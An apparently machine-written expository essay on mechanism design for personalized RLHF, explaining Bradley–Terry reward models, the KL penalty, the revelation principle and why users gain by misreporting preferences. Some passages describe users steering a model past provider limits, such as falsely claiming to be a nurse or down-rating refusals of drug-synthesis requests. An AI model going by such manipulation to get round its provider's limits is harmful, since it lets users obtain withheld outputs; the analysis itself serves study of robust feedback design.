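# Incentive compatibility and strategic reporting when a model learns one person's preferences

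## How a model learns one person's preferences, and what mechanism design asks of it

A rule for collecting information from people is incentive compatible when each person does best, judged by their own preferences, by answering truthfully. Economists developed the idea for settings like auctions and votes, where participants know things the organizer doesn't and can profit from distorting their answers. The same problem arises when a language model learns to suit one person, because that person supplies the evidence about their own tastes and then uses the resulting model. If they understand how training treats the evidence, they can choose their answers for their effect on the model.

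The user is the person whose feedback trains the model and who then uses it. The provider is the organization that runs the training and sets limits on what the model may do. The learner is the training procedure, which turns the user's reports into a personalized model. A report is any signal that the learner treats as evidence of preference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists comparisons, numerical scores, corrections, remarks in plain language and implicit signals (clicks are a familiar example).

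### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the family of methods that use people's judgments of a system's behavior, rather than an engineer's formula, to define what the system should aim for. The most common kind of judgment is a comparison, in which the user sees a prompt and two candidate answers and picks the better one. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) notes that people are often better at saying which of two outcomes they prefer than at putting a number on either.

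To get from picks to something a computer can optimize, the learner needs a theory of how picks arise. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every answer a hidden score r and treats each pick as a noisy reflection of the scores. The probability that the user picks answer a over answer b is

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1.

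Suppose a user's score for a short answer is 2 and their score for a long one is 1. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, the model predicts that the user will pick the short answer 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%, of the time. A gap of 2 would raise that to 88%, and a gap of 3 to 95%. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. The model therefore represents strength of preference only as consistency of choice. Someone who picks the short answer 95 times in 100 appears to care about three times as much as someone who picks it 73 times.

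In practice nobody judges the same two answers a hundred times, so the learner has to generalize from the pairs it has to pairs the user never saw. It does this with a reward model, a learned function that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score for how much a person would like that answer. The standard construction takes a language model and adds a small layer that outputs a single number. Training then minimizes, over all the recorded picks, the loss

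−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer 1 point below the rejected one, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores toward the order the user gave.

The last step changes the language model itself. The learner adjusts it toward answers that the reward model scores highly, but subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is normally the language model as it stood before this step. Write x for a prompt, y for an answer, π for the model in training and π₀ for the reference model. The learner maximizes

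average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over answers drawn from π, and it is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. The number β sets how large the penalty is for diverging from π₀.

Lambert describes this penalty as the most popular safeguard of its kind, present in most RLHF systems as of 2026. It is needed because the reward model only approximates the person's judgment, and does so best on answers like the ones it learned from. Without such a restraint, a model can produce repeated text, sudden changes of language, or mathematics that is easy to follow but badly wrong. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) add in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the answers varied, whereas a model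 trained to maximize reward alone might settle on a single high-scoring reply.

The best model under this objective has a simple form:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. When we compare two answers to the same prompt, Z(x) drops out. The odds of a against b in the trained model are the odds in the reference model multiplied by exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β).

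Suppose the reference model gives a long answer 80% of the time and a short one 20%, and consider the earlier user whose gap is 1 in favor of short answers. With β at 1, the odds of a short answer rise from 0.25 to 0.68, a probability of about 40%, so this user still gets long answers most of the time despite clearly preferring short ones. The probability of a short answer rises to 65% with β at 0.5 and 97% with β at 0.2. It also reaches 65% with β at 1 if the learner believes the gap is 2. Lowering the penalty has the same effect in the formula as a stronger preference, which makes exaggeration tempting.

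Rafailov and colleagues propose direct preference optimization, which drops the separate reward model. They rearrange the formula so that an answer's score is a function of how much more probable the answer is under the trained model than under the reference model, then fit the language model directly to the comparisons. Both methods aim for the same optimum, so in principle the user faces the same incentives under either, though actual training runs may well produce different models.

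### Fitting one person

Standard RLHF trains one reward model on comparisons pooled from many people. Personalization has to work with the few comparisons that one person supplies. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which tests a method for fitting reward models to individuals, allows 50 comparisons per new user in its experiments on Reddit summaries. Because individual data is so limited, most methods rely heavily on other people's data and fit only a small part of the model to the individual.

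One way a model can learn one person's preferences is through a personal reward model. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes versions that split the score into a universal component, for what nearly everyone wants from an answer, and a component for the particular user.

A user vector is a simpler way to do something similar. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, represent each answer by a list of features that all users share, and each user by a list of weights on those features. An answer's score for a user is the sum of its features, each multiplied by that user's weight. A user with a weight of 2 on brevity and −1 on jokes will have a different favorite from a user with those weights reversed, and the learner only has to estimate the weights.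 Learned features are rarely this easy to name. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) personalizes the Bradley–Terry model by giving each type of person a separate reward function.

Another approach changes only a few of the language model's own parameters. In *Aplaud*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) freeze a shared set of adjustments and learn a compact correction for each user. They test this on predicting how individuals answer surveys.

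The most familiar method is the stored profile. The system keeps notes about the user and gives them to the model along with each new question, without changing any parameters. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have all adopted memory that persists across sessions. How much a note affects the answer depends on the instructions around it. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) prints two sets of instructions. One tells the assistant to use the notes where they are relevant, and the other makes a personalized answer the primary goal, even for factual questions. Profiles don't always help. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that pasting them directly into the input of ordinary reward models made the models perform worse.

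For the purpose of incentives, these methods look much alike, since each takes in reports and produces a personalized model. The one complication is that Park and colleagues learn shared features from everybody's comparisons, so one user's reports affect everyone's model a little. With many users this effect should be small, and an analysis of a single user can reasonably hold the shared features fixed.

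### Reports as choices

So far, this section has treated the user's picks as data. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes feedback as "elicited through a mechanism, not passively observed", and the people who give it may have their own reasons for what they say. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand how the system combines their answers. Users can learn enough to act strategically without seeing a loss function, which few ever will. For example, a user who notices that one emphatic complaint shortens every later answer can start choosing complaints for their effect.

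Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies which rules to set when the people under them will respond in their own interest. A person's type, θ, is what they know and the designer doesn't, which consists of their preferences and any relevant facts about them, such as whether they work as a nurse. The person sends a report, and an announced outcome rule maps that report, or everyone's reports together, to an outcome. The utility u(outcome, θ) measures how good that outcome is for someone of type θ. The mechanism is the announced rule together with the reports it accepts. In our case, the outcome is a personalized model, and utility is how well that model serves the user, as the user sees it.

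The simplest mechanisms to reason about are direct ones, in which the report is just a claim about one's type. Truthful reporting then means reporting θ. A misreport is some other claim, θ′, that the person makes because of what it will do to the outcome. Let f be the rule that turns reported types into outcomes. The rule is strategyproof if, for each person,

u(f(θ, others), θ) ≥ u(f(θ′, others), θ)

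for every true type θ, every alternative θ′ and everything that the others might report. Economists also call this dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. There is a weaker standard, Bayesian incentive compatibility, which asks only that truth be best on average, given what the person believes about the others. With a single user there are no others, and both standards reduce to u(f(θ), θ) ≥ u(f(θ′), θ). No type may envy what it could have had by posing as another.

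The classic strategyproof rule is the second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analyzed in 1961. Bids are sealed, and the highest bidder wins the item but pays the second-highest bid. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining people's preferences, gives the example of bids of 2, 6, 4 and 1, where the second bidder wins and pays 4. If the bids are honest, the winner gets an item worth 6 to them for 4, a gain of 2. Any other bid above 4 would have given the same result, and a bid below 4 would have lost. The bidder who values the item at 4 could win only by bidding above 6, and would then pay 6 for something worth 4 to them. No bidder can gain by lying, because a bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not what they pay if they do. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays their own bid, an honest bid of 6 would win but leave no profit. That bidder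 would do better by bidding just over 4, but they don't know the other bids, so they will guess and bid low.

Plain averaging of ratings is not incentive compatible, because a person can gain by misreporting. Suppose three people share one model, each states how long its answers should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and the provider sets the length to the mean. Two of them say 6 and 7, and the third wants 5. If she says 5, the mean is 6, but if she says 2, the mean is 5, which is what she wants. Park and colleagues mention the same behavior in online ratings, where users give extreme scores to move the overall rating closer to their own view. Proposals for strategyproof RLHF, including the median-based learner that *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes, try to limit this kind of manipulation. A user with their own model has no other raters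 to counteract, but the reference model acts somewhat like one, because the penalty pulls the result toward it and away from what the user asked for.

Strategyproofness is easy to achieve on its own. A provider that gives everyone the same model, whatever they report, has a strategyproof rule, because no misreport can change the model anyone receives. It is harder to personalize the model, which requires using people's reports, while keeping truthful reporting the best strategy.

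### The revelation principle

The revelation principle limits how far a designer can escape the problem with a cleverer procedure, such as several rounds of questions, a points system, or a slider whose effect the user learns by trial. If any mechanism leads to a certain outcome for each combination of types when each person plays a dominant strategy (one that is best whatever the others do), then some strategyproof direct mechanism produces the same outcomes. *Incentive compatibility and the Revelation Principle* (badger, 2014), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the short proof, which is easiest to follow for one person.

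For any mechanism with outcome rule g, let m(θ) be the best message for a person of type θ. A new mechanism can ask for the person's type and send the best message for that type on their behalf. A person of type θ then gets g(m(θ)) if they report truthfully and g(m(θ′)) if they report θ′ instead. They could have gotten the second outcome in the original mechanism by sending m(θ′), and it is no better for them, because m(θ) was their best message. So they have no reason to lie. With several people, the same argument applies to each of them, whatever the others report.

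Versions of the principle also cover weaker standards of rational play. badger gives the example of a first-price auction in which everyone settles on bidding 90% of what the item is worth to them. The organizer could instead ask for true values, give the item to the person who reports the highest, and charge them 90% of that value. Honest reports then lead to the same winner and price as the original auction.

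To find out whether a goal is achievable, a theorist only needs to search the direct mechanisms in which reporting truthfully is optimal for the user. If none of them achieves the goal, no other interface or sequence of questions will either, as long as the possible outcomes and the users' preferences over them stay the same. The search also gets easier as the provider learns more about the user, because each type the provider can rule out removes some of the inequalities that the rule has to satisfy. A rule that was already incentive compatible remains so.

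The principle is less useful as a recipe for building products, and badger lists several reasons. A full type may be too complicated to communicate. That is the case here, because nobody can report their preferences over all possible answers to all possible prompts, so learners rely on comparisons instead. People may also worry about privacy, or doubt that the organizer will stick to the announced rule once it knows their type. The proof requires the organizer to commit to that rule, and a provider that reserves the right to retrain the model next month on the same answers hasn't done so. Finally, the principle guarantees only that honest reporting is one equilibrium of the direct mechanism. When several people report, there may be other, worse equilibria.

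### Two separate questions

The user wants a model that suits them. The provider may want that too, but it also has limits to enforce, including some on restricted behavior, meaning outputs that it withholds from some or all users. The learner is a procedure whose only aims are those the provider built into its objective and its penalty.

For these three parties, whether the scheme works depends on whether the reports are true and whether the resulting model is acceptable, given the provider's limits. In an ordinary auction these are linked, because honest bids also get the item to the bidder who values it most. With a personalized model, either condition can hold without the other. Suppose a user asks for instructions for synthesizing a drug and rates every refusal as a bad answer. Stanford observes that such a refusal may protect the user, other people, or both, but the low ratings may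 still be entirely sincere. A learner that took them at face value would have true reports but produce a model that the provider can't release. Another user might privately enjoy insults but claim to like courteous replies because a colleague can see the profile. That report is false, but no provider would object to the resulting model.

The revelation principle shows that honest reporting does not by itself keep models within the provider's limits. If users have been getting models well past those limits by exaggerating their taste for some restricted behavior, the provider could switch to a direct mechanism that asks for their true preferences and applies the same exaggeration itself. Every user would then report honestly and receive exactly the same model as before.

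## What counts as a truthful report of a preference

A mechanism is strategyproof if no one can do better by misreporting than by reporting truthfully, so applying the term requires knowing what a truthful report would be. In an auction, it is a bid equal to the highest price the bidder would pay. It is less clear what, if anything, a user asserts by clicking a thumbs-up under an answer. They may have enjoyed the answer, want more like it, or think a good assistant would reply that way, and any one of these can be true without the others.

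### What the truth might be

One possible definition of a truthful report is the label the user would give if they ignored its effect on the model. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) formalize this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* for systems that recommend songs or videos. A naive user reacts to each item in whatever way is most enjoyable at that moment. A strategic user chooses reactions to get the most enjoyment over the whole run of recommendations, given what they believe about the algorithm. Platforms typically assume that users are naive and treat their behavior as ground truth.

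This works well for listening time, since a naive listener skips a song when they stop enjoying it. It works badly for buttons, because clicking "like" needn't make a song any more pleasant to hear. In the model, a user can get the same payoff from clicking "like" or "dislike", and a naive user in that position has no reason to prefer either button. "Like" is the honest choice because of a convention about what the button means, and the user's enjoyment doesn't determine that convention.

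Naive labels are also hard to find. Cen and colleagues had 750 people listen to songs on a custom music player. Those told that the algorithm mainly tracked likes and dislikes clicked those buttons 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 times for those told that it mainly tracked listening time. A third group, asked to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora, fell in between. People seem to arrive with a theory of what the algorithm tracks, so asking what someone would click if clicks had no effect may mean asking about a situation they have rarely been in.

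A truthful report could also be the choice the user would endorse on reflection. Someone who laughs at cruel jokes might decide, after thinking it over, that they don't want an assistant that tells such jokes. This standard has more moral appeal than the naive one, but under it, a user who considers how their label will affect the model is no longer being dishonest, because a reflective choice is already a choice about what the model should be like.

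The user can also tell the model what to do instead of giving it evidence. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) separates instructions from descriptions, using the example of a guide teaching someone to pick mushrooms. An instruction names an action, such as picking the spotted red one. A description gives the value of a feature, such as "blue is worth −2", and unlike an instruction, it is true or false of the guide's actual rewards. Suppose a user wants three sentences and has noticed that asking for one produces three. Writing "answer in one sentence" misstates no fact, but writing "I only like one-sentence answers" misstates their preference, although the two messages may well produce the same model.

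People may rarely give pure instructions when they can say whatever they like. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), 104 pairs of people played a teaching game with free-form messages, and commands appeared in only 6% of episodes. Teachers mostly evaluated what the learner had done or described what was valuable, partly because spelling out the best route in this game was harder than saying which features to look for.

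### Extension, evidence and authority

A provider's reason for asking determines which of these truths it should want. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that a person's labels can play. On the extension model, annotators answer as the designers would. On the evidence model, their labels are independent evidence about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers. On the authority model, their labels give the designers a reason to act because of who the annotators are, whether or not the labels match any correct answer. Coyne writes about paid annotators and pooled data, but the distinction also applies to a single user, and "misreport" means something different in each role.

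Under extension, where a rater applies someone else's standard, a sincere report of the rater's own taste can be wrong. OpenAI's researchers wrote that in their InstructGPT project they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened prospective labelers for agreement with their judgments. A labeler there who rated answers by personal taste would have been misreporting, even if they felt honest. Personalizing a model's style has little need for extension, but the role becomes relevant when a provider asks users to flag answers that break its rules. The provider then wants users to apply the rule, whether or not they like it.

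If a user's report is treated as evidence of their preference, a misreport is a false statement about that preference, which almost no one else can observe. The Bradley–Terry model treats reports this way by assuming that each option already has a score before the user picks between them.

Coyne argues that asking people which output they prefer can be an invitation to decide rather than a request for evidence. When people answer with that authority, there may be nothing for them to misstate. A voter who backs their second choice to keep out their third has voted strategically, but few people would call the ballot a lie. An exercise of authority goes wrong instead when the person decides something that wasn't theirs to decide.

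Coyne doubts that a lone annotator has any authority simply by being an annotator. On this view, annotators gain authority by being a random or representative sample of the public and by the designers' consent. A user shaping their own assistant has a stronger claim to authority, because they are deciding how it talks to them and the provider has invited them to do so. That claim does not extend to decisions that affect other people's interests. The sincere low ratings for refusals to explain drug synthesis, from the previous section, are accurate evidence of what the user prefers, but they carry no authority over what the model may output.

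The wording of a question can push people toward one role or another. "Which best fits company policy?" suggests extension, and "do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" suggests authority. Coyne warns that vague instructions produce a mixture, with some annotators guessing at the designers' views while others report or legislate. A bare thumbs-up button gives users almost no guidance about what to report. If the user takes it to mean "do this more" and the learner treats it as "I enjoyed this", the resulting model will be wrong even though the user answered truthfully.

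A provider could reduce the confusion by announcing what each report means. Some reports that would have been lies would then become truthful, even if users kept sending the same ones. For example, a listener might dislike a song but click the button under it because they want that genre. If the provider has said the button means "more like this", that click is truthful. For incentives, the button's label matters less than whether users get the best results by following the announced meaning.

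### Labels with no preference behind them

All of this assumes that the user has a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many labels in RLHF data don't reflect one. They place responses on a spectrum from non-attitudes, which are answers people give because somebody asked, to genuine preferences, which hold steady over time and across rewordings. In between are constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question makes salient, and which carry a partial signal. Measurement artifacts, such as a rating from someone who didn't read the reply, are failures of the procedure.

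Their evidence comes from two datasets. In PRISM, where people rate models' replies in conversation, they found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same reply to the same prompt from the same model at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 of these by hand as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One annotator rated a routine reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. They didn't match cases on the rest of the conversation, so some people may have had good reasons to change their scores.

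The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs of those prompts to be the same request in different words. The two ratings a person gave a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases and by 15 points or less in 70.8%.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, but their appendix suggests the figure is 11.3%. In their simulated panels of five, 17 of 150 prompts flip when the panels contain only the more consistent half of the annotators. The 18.6% seems to come from adding the 11 prompts that flip when the panels contain only the less consistent half, which makes 28 prompts, or 18.7%. They also state that filtering shifts average ratings by 13.2 points,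 but that is the gap between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the overall average by roughly 6.6 points.

The measure of inconsistency behind these figures also has a problem. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. But Li and colleagues deliberately wrote prompts that range from benign to plainly dangerous. Someone who rates a mild question about self-harm at 10 and an alarming one at 90 varies a lot within the theme, but may be judging carefully. The repeated and reworded items are therefore better evidence than the flipped majorities that labels can be unstable. Those items cover harm ratings and chat replies of all kinds, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better.

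If a user has no view about which of two greetings is better (a non-attitude), no label is a misreport, so a user who wants to steer the model can choose either label without being dishonest. Consistency checks don't help much against such a user. Someone following a fixed plan to get a certain model may well answer more consistently than someone answering sincerely, so a provider that discards erratic labels could give the strategic user more weight.

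### A false reward function or a flipped label

Formal work on strategic feedback needs a definition of a lie. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that each labeler has a true reward function, given by weights θ* on known features of an answer. The algorithm fixes the comparisons in advance. A truthful labeler's picks are random draws from the Bradley–Terry probabilities that θ* implies, while a misreporting labeler chooses other weights θ̃ and draws every pick from the probabilities they imply. Strategyproofness then has to hold only on average over the draws.

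This rules out looking at one's honest answers and changing a few, which is what most people would first think of as cheating. Kleine Buening and colleagues exclude it because it would blur manipulation with "post hoc noise correction". For example, suppose the earlier user, who has a gap of 1 in favor of short answers, compares a short and a long answer ten times, and the learner estimates the gap from how often they pick the short one. The true gap implies 73% short picks. With the reference model and penalty from before, that gap should lead to short answers 40% of the time.

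By bad luck, the user picks the short answer only 6 times. The learner estimates a gap of ln(6/4), or 0.41, and the trained model gives short answers 27% of the time. If the user flips one label, the estimate rises to 0.85 and the probability to 37%, so the altered data describe the user better than the honest data did. If the user had picked the short answer 8 times, the estimate would be 1.39 and the probability 50%, and flipping one label would raise them to 2.20 and 69%. Chance therefore determines whether flipping a label corrects the estimate or exaggerates the preference. Comparing whole distributions avoids having to decide which it did.

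A guarantee against false reward functions covers only the lies that a reward function can express. A user might instead answer 49 comparisons sincerely and reverse the one they expect to matter most, or favor A over B, B over C and C over A, a pattern that no set of scores makes likely. Because the comparisons are fixed, the definition also does not cover a user who steers training by choosing which prompts to write or which answers to rate. And it assumes that θ* exists, which Ghafouri and colleagues question.

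### Four users

A user who mildly prefers short answers might pick the short one every time to look emphatic. Each pick is truthful, since the user does prefer the short answer, but the frequency of the picks misrepresents how strong the preference is, because the learner infers strength from frequency. A user who scores an answer 10 out of 10 while thinking it worth a 7 is lying more plainly. Both users are reporting strategically, and both leave the learner with an inflated estimate, which does damage when it has to trade brevity against completeness. However, someone with a weak but perfectly steady preference would sincerely make the same picks as the first user. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent such a person, so it's impossible to tell from the picks alone who is exaggerating.

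A teacher also chooses labels for their effect, usually with better motives. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), people trained a dog whose early behavior the experimenters had set as bad, alright or good. When the dog later took the same action in every condition, feedback tended to be positive if it had behaved badly before and negative otherwise. The trainers were grading improvement, which isn't lying but misleads a learner that treats praise as a fixed score for the action. One participant in Cen and colleagues' study gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they love the band and wanted more punk. The rating is false as a report about the song, but it is a cooperative way to get the right music, and it helps a learner that generalizes from song to band.

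Whether teaching helps therefore depends on what the learner assumes. The speaker in Sumers and colleagues' model picks whatever words lead the listener to the best choices, and its objective doesn't reward truth for its own sake. Their "pragmatic" listener works backward from the words to the rewards that would have made a helpful speaker choose them. If the listener's assumption about the speaker is wrong, its inferences are wrong too, so a learner built for teachers could misread a user who was only saying what they liked. A mechanism that rewards teaching isn't strategyproof, but that doesn't harm a provider that shares the user's aim.

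Some users reject what they enjoy because they want less of it. Some of Cen and colleagues' participants described withholding a thumbs-up from songs they liked because they feared it would fill their feed with similar ones. By the naive standard this is a misreport, and it makes a learner worse at predicting enjoyment. By the reflective standard it may be the most truthful report available, and if the button is an instruction, it can't be false. A listener who wants this song but not fifty like it is compensating for a crude learner and would stop if the learner generalized more carefully, but a listener at odds with their own impulses would still have that conflict.

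A simpler case is a user who falsely claims to be a nurse to get franker answers about drug doses. This is a lie about a fact that neither reflection nor authority over their own assistant can change. The user's comparisons may all be sincere, in which case a test of their preference labels would not detect the lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues' definition does not cover it either, because it applies only to reward weights. The lie does harm if the learner relies on what real nurses want or need, or if the provider allows nurses outputs that it withholds from others, so providers may want to check such facts. The user could instead have asked openly for the answers a nurse would get, and the provider could have considered the request and refused.

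## When a single user gains from misreporting

A user who falsely claims to be a nurse wants something the provider would otherwise withhold. Matters of taste are usually different, because few providers object to shorter answers or more jokes. In the simplest case, nobody has a reason to misstate their tastes to a system whose purpose is to satisfy them.

### The baseline

Suppose the provider has a fixed set of models, M, and the learner gives each user the model in M that is best according to their report. A user who reports θ′ gets f(θ′), the model m in M with the highest u(m, θ′). The user's true type is θ, and they care only about u(m, θ).

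If the user reports truthfully, they get f(θ). No model in M is better for them, because the learner found f(θ) by searching M for the highest u(m, θ). If they report θ′ instead, they get f(θ′), which is also in M. So

u(f(θ), θ) ≥ u(f(θ′), θ),

which is the condition for strategyproofness with one user. The proof works for any preferences and any set of models. If M contains a terse, a medium and a chatty model, a user who likes the medium one best can only keep it or lose it by lying.

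One method that Park and colleagues propose comes close to this. It sorts users into clusters and trains one reward model per cluster. A user gains little by lying if the learner gives each user the cluster's model that best suits their reports and one person's data barely affects the clusters. The worst-case loss that Kleine Buening and colleagues attribute to strategyproofness also disappears when there is only one labeler, because the learner has no others to satisfy.

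The proof assumes that the learner maximizes the user's own utility, relies on nothing but their report, and can represent what the report says. Personalization in practice departs from this in four main ways:

- The learner subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model.
- The learner combines the user's reports with other people's.
- The reward model is too simple to represent the user's taste.
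- The provider has an aim that the user doesn't share.

Each departure creates its own reason to misreport, even if the questions are fixed in advance and the user's answers can't steer later ones.

### A penalty toward the reference model

For example, a reference model might give a terse reply 1% of the time and a long one otherwise, while a user's true reward gap is 2 in favor of terse replies. If the user reports this gap truthfully, training with a penalty weight β of 1 multiplies the odds of a terse reply by exp(2), from 1/99 to about 0.075, so the user gets terse replies 7% of the time. If they report a gap of 6 instead, the odds become exp(6)/99, or about 4.1, and they get terse replies 80% of the time.

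The user can easily carry out the exaggeration by picking the terse reply every time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 2 means picking it in 88% of comparisons, or about 44 out of 50, while a gap of 6 means picking it in 99.8%, or most likely all 50. But a perfect record makes the result harder to predict. The loss keeps falling as the estimated gap grows, so no finite gap fits best, and where the estimate stops depends on details of the training that users rarely know.

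The user gains by exaggerating because the user and the learner maximize different things. Kleine Buening and colleagues define a labeler's utility as the average reward of the trained model, with no penalty term. If a terse reply is worth 2 to our user and a long one 0, a model trained on honest reports gives them 0.14 on average, and one trained on exaggerated reports gives them 1.61. A user like this always gains by exaggerating further.

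If the user minds departures from the reference model exactly as much as the learner does, their utility is average reward minus β × KL. This comes to 0.06 when they report honestly and −1.60 when they exaggerate. This user should tell the truth, because the learner is again maximizing exactly what they want.

Most users probably fall somewhere between these two. They don't care about the reference model for its own sake, but they care about some of what the penalty protects, such as coherent sentences. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people judged summaries from models trained to different distances from the reference. Quality first improved with distance, then got worse as the models overfitted the reward. A user who exaggerates would therefore want to stop at some point. That point needn't match the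 provider's β, which is typically the same for everyone.

The incentive is also much stronger for people with unusual tastes. A user who prefers long replies by a gap of 2 would already get them 99.9% of the time from the same reference model, so they would gain almost nothing by exaggerating.

### Pooling with other users

Suppose the learner estimates how much humor a user wants, on a scale from 0 for none to 1 for a joke in every answer. One user's true taste is 0.8 and the population mean is 0.2. Because the learner has only a few of this user's ratings, it gives their report and the population mean equal weight. An honest report of 0.8 produces an estimate of 0.5. If the learner accepts reports above 1, a report of 1.4 produces an estimate of (1.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.8, the user's true taste.

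In general, if the learner puts weight w on the user's report and 1 − w on the population mean m, a user with taste t gets what they want by reporting

t + ((1 − w)/w) × (t − m).

The exaggeration grows with the user's distance from the mean and shrinks as the learner gives more weight to the user's own data. With a weight of 0.8, a report of 0.95 would be enough. Cen and colleagues mention theoretical work in which Haupt and colleagues (2023) find the same pattern in recommendation systems, where users accentuate how they differ from others and minorities are especially affected.

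A cap on reports limits the gain from exaggerating but doesn't make honesty optimal. If the scale stops at 1, our user, whose taste is 0.8, reports 1 and gets 0.6, which is still closer to 0.8 than the 0.5 an honest report would produce. Everyone whose taste is 0.6 or above has the same best report, so the learner can no longer distinguish a person who wants a few more jokes from one who wants them constantly. A user with a taste of 0.8 who doesn't know to exaggerate also gets a worse result than one who does.

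When several people share one outcome, as in the earlier example of averaged answer lengths, a common way to discourage exaggeration is to use the median instead of the mean. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2016), in *Truthful Univariate Estimators*, explain that someone whose ideal is already above the median can't raise it by reporting a higher number. But the median offers little help with personalization, because one report among thousands would hardly move it and everyone would get nearly the same model.

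### A reward model too simple for the taste

Some users have preferences that the reward model cannot represent. Suppose a user likes short answers to factual questions but long bedtime stories, with a gap of 2 in each case, and the reward model has a single weight for length. If half the comparisons are about facts and half about stories, the user's honest choices cancel out. If the reference model gives short and long answers equally often, the trained model will too, and the user will get the length they want half the time.

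If 90% of the user's real requests are factual, they can do better by judging stories as if they wanted those short too. The learner then estimates a gap of 2 in favor of short answers for both kinds of request. With β at 1, 88% of answers are short, and the user gets the right length about 80% of the time. The user would gain nothing from this lie if the learner used a separate weight for stories.

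The economists Kfir Eliaz and Ran Spiegler show that a user can gain by lying to a learner that uses a simplified model, even when the learner's only goal is to predict what is best for the user. In their setting, the user reports yes-or-no facts about themselves, and the learner uses other people's data to estimate how each fact affects the ideal outcome. To keep the model simple, the learner drops facts that seem to have little effect. *On incentive-compatible estimators* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2022) gives an example with three facts and perfectly accurate data.

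Suppose a learner predicts how spicy a user's recipes should be from whether they cook Thai food, love baking, and love mild cheese. Each fact is true of half of all users. The ideal level is 5 for someone with none of the three. Cooking Thai food adds 1.1, while loving baking and loving mild cheese each subtract 0.9. The learner drops every effect smaller than 1, so it ignores baking and cheese. Its predictions still have to match the average ideal level across users, which those two facts lower by 0.9, so its prediction for someone with none of the three falls to 4.1. If that person falsely claims to cook Thai food, they get 5.2, which is much closer to the 5 they want.

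Eliaz and Spiegler say that the problem comes from dropping variables, and that ridge regression, which shrinks every effect but drops none, keeps users truthful. But their condition for when lying helps a user seems to contradict this when there are two facts. Suppose one fact adds 1 to the ideal level, the other subtracts 4, and the learner halves both effects. A user for whom neither fact is true wants 5, but gets 4.25 by being honest and 4.75 by falsely claiming the first fact. Shrinkage alone can therefore give users a reason to lie, much as it did with the pooled estimate of humor. Ordinary least squares, which neither drops nor shrinks effects, keeps users truthful in their model.

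Eliaz and Spiegler's earlier paper, *The Model Selection Curse* (2018), found a stranger incentive to lie when the learner considers only one fact about each person. A user can gain by lying about the fact because the learner's decision to keep it is itself informative. Suppose the learner compares one earlier person who has the fact with one who doesn't, and keeps the fact only if their measured ideal levels differ by at least 5. The true difference is 1, but each measurement is 1 too low 80% of the time and 4 too high 20% of the time.

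The apparent difference reaches 5 only when the person with the fact measures 4 too high and the other measures 1 too low. In that case, a user who has the fact gets a result 4 above their ideal by admitting it and 2 below by denying it. In every other case the learner ignores the fact, so lying doesn't change the result. If errors are equally likely in either direction, honesty is best again.

These results require users to have fairly specific beliefs about the learner's data. In Eliaz and Spiegler's model with several facts, someone who has no idea whether each fact raises or lowers the prediction has no reason to lie. But people can discover a useful lie by trial and error, for instance by deleting their browser cookies and seeing whether the recommendations improve.

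Real reward models also misinterpret people's choices. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that models trained to imitate human preferences can rely on features, such as verbosity, that diverge from what people want. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites similar findings for length, assertiveness and agreement with the user. A user who picks a long answer because it is well argued may therefore get longer answers instead of better arguments. If the user notices, they have a reason to reject some good answers just for being long.

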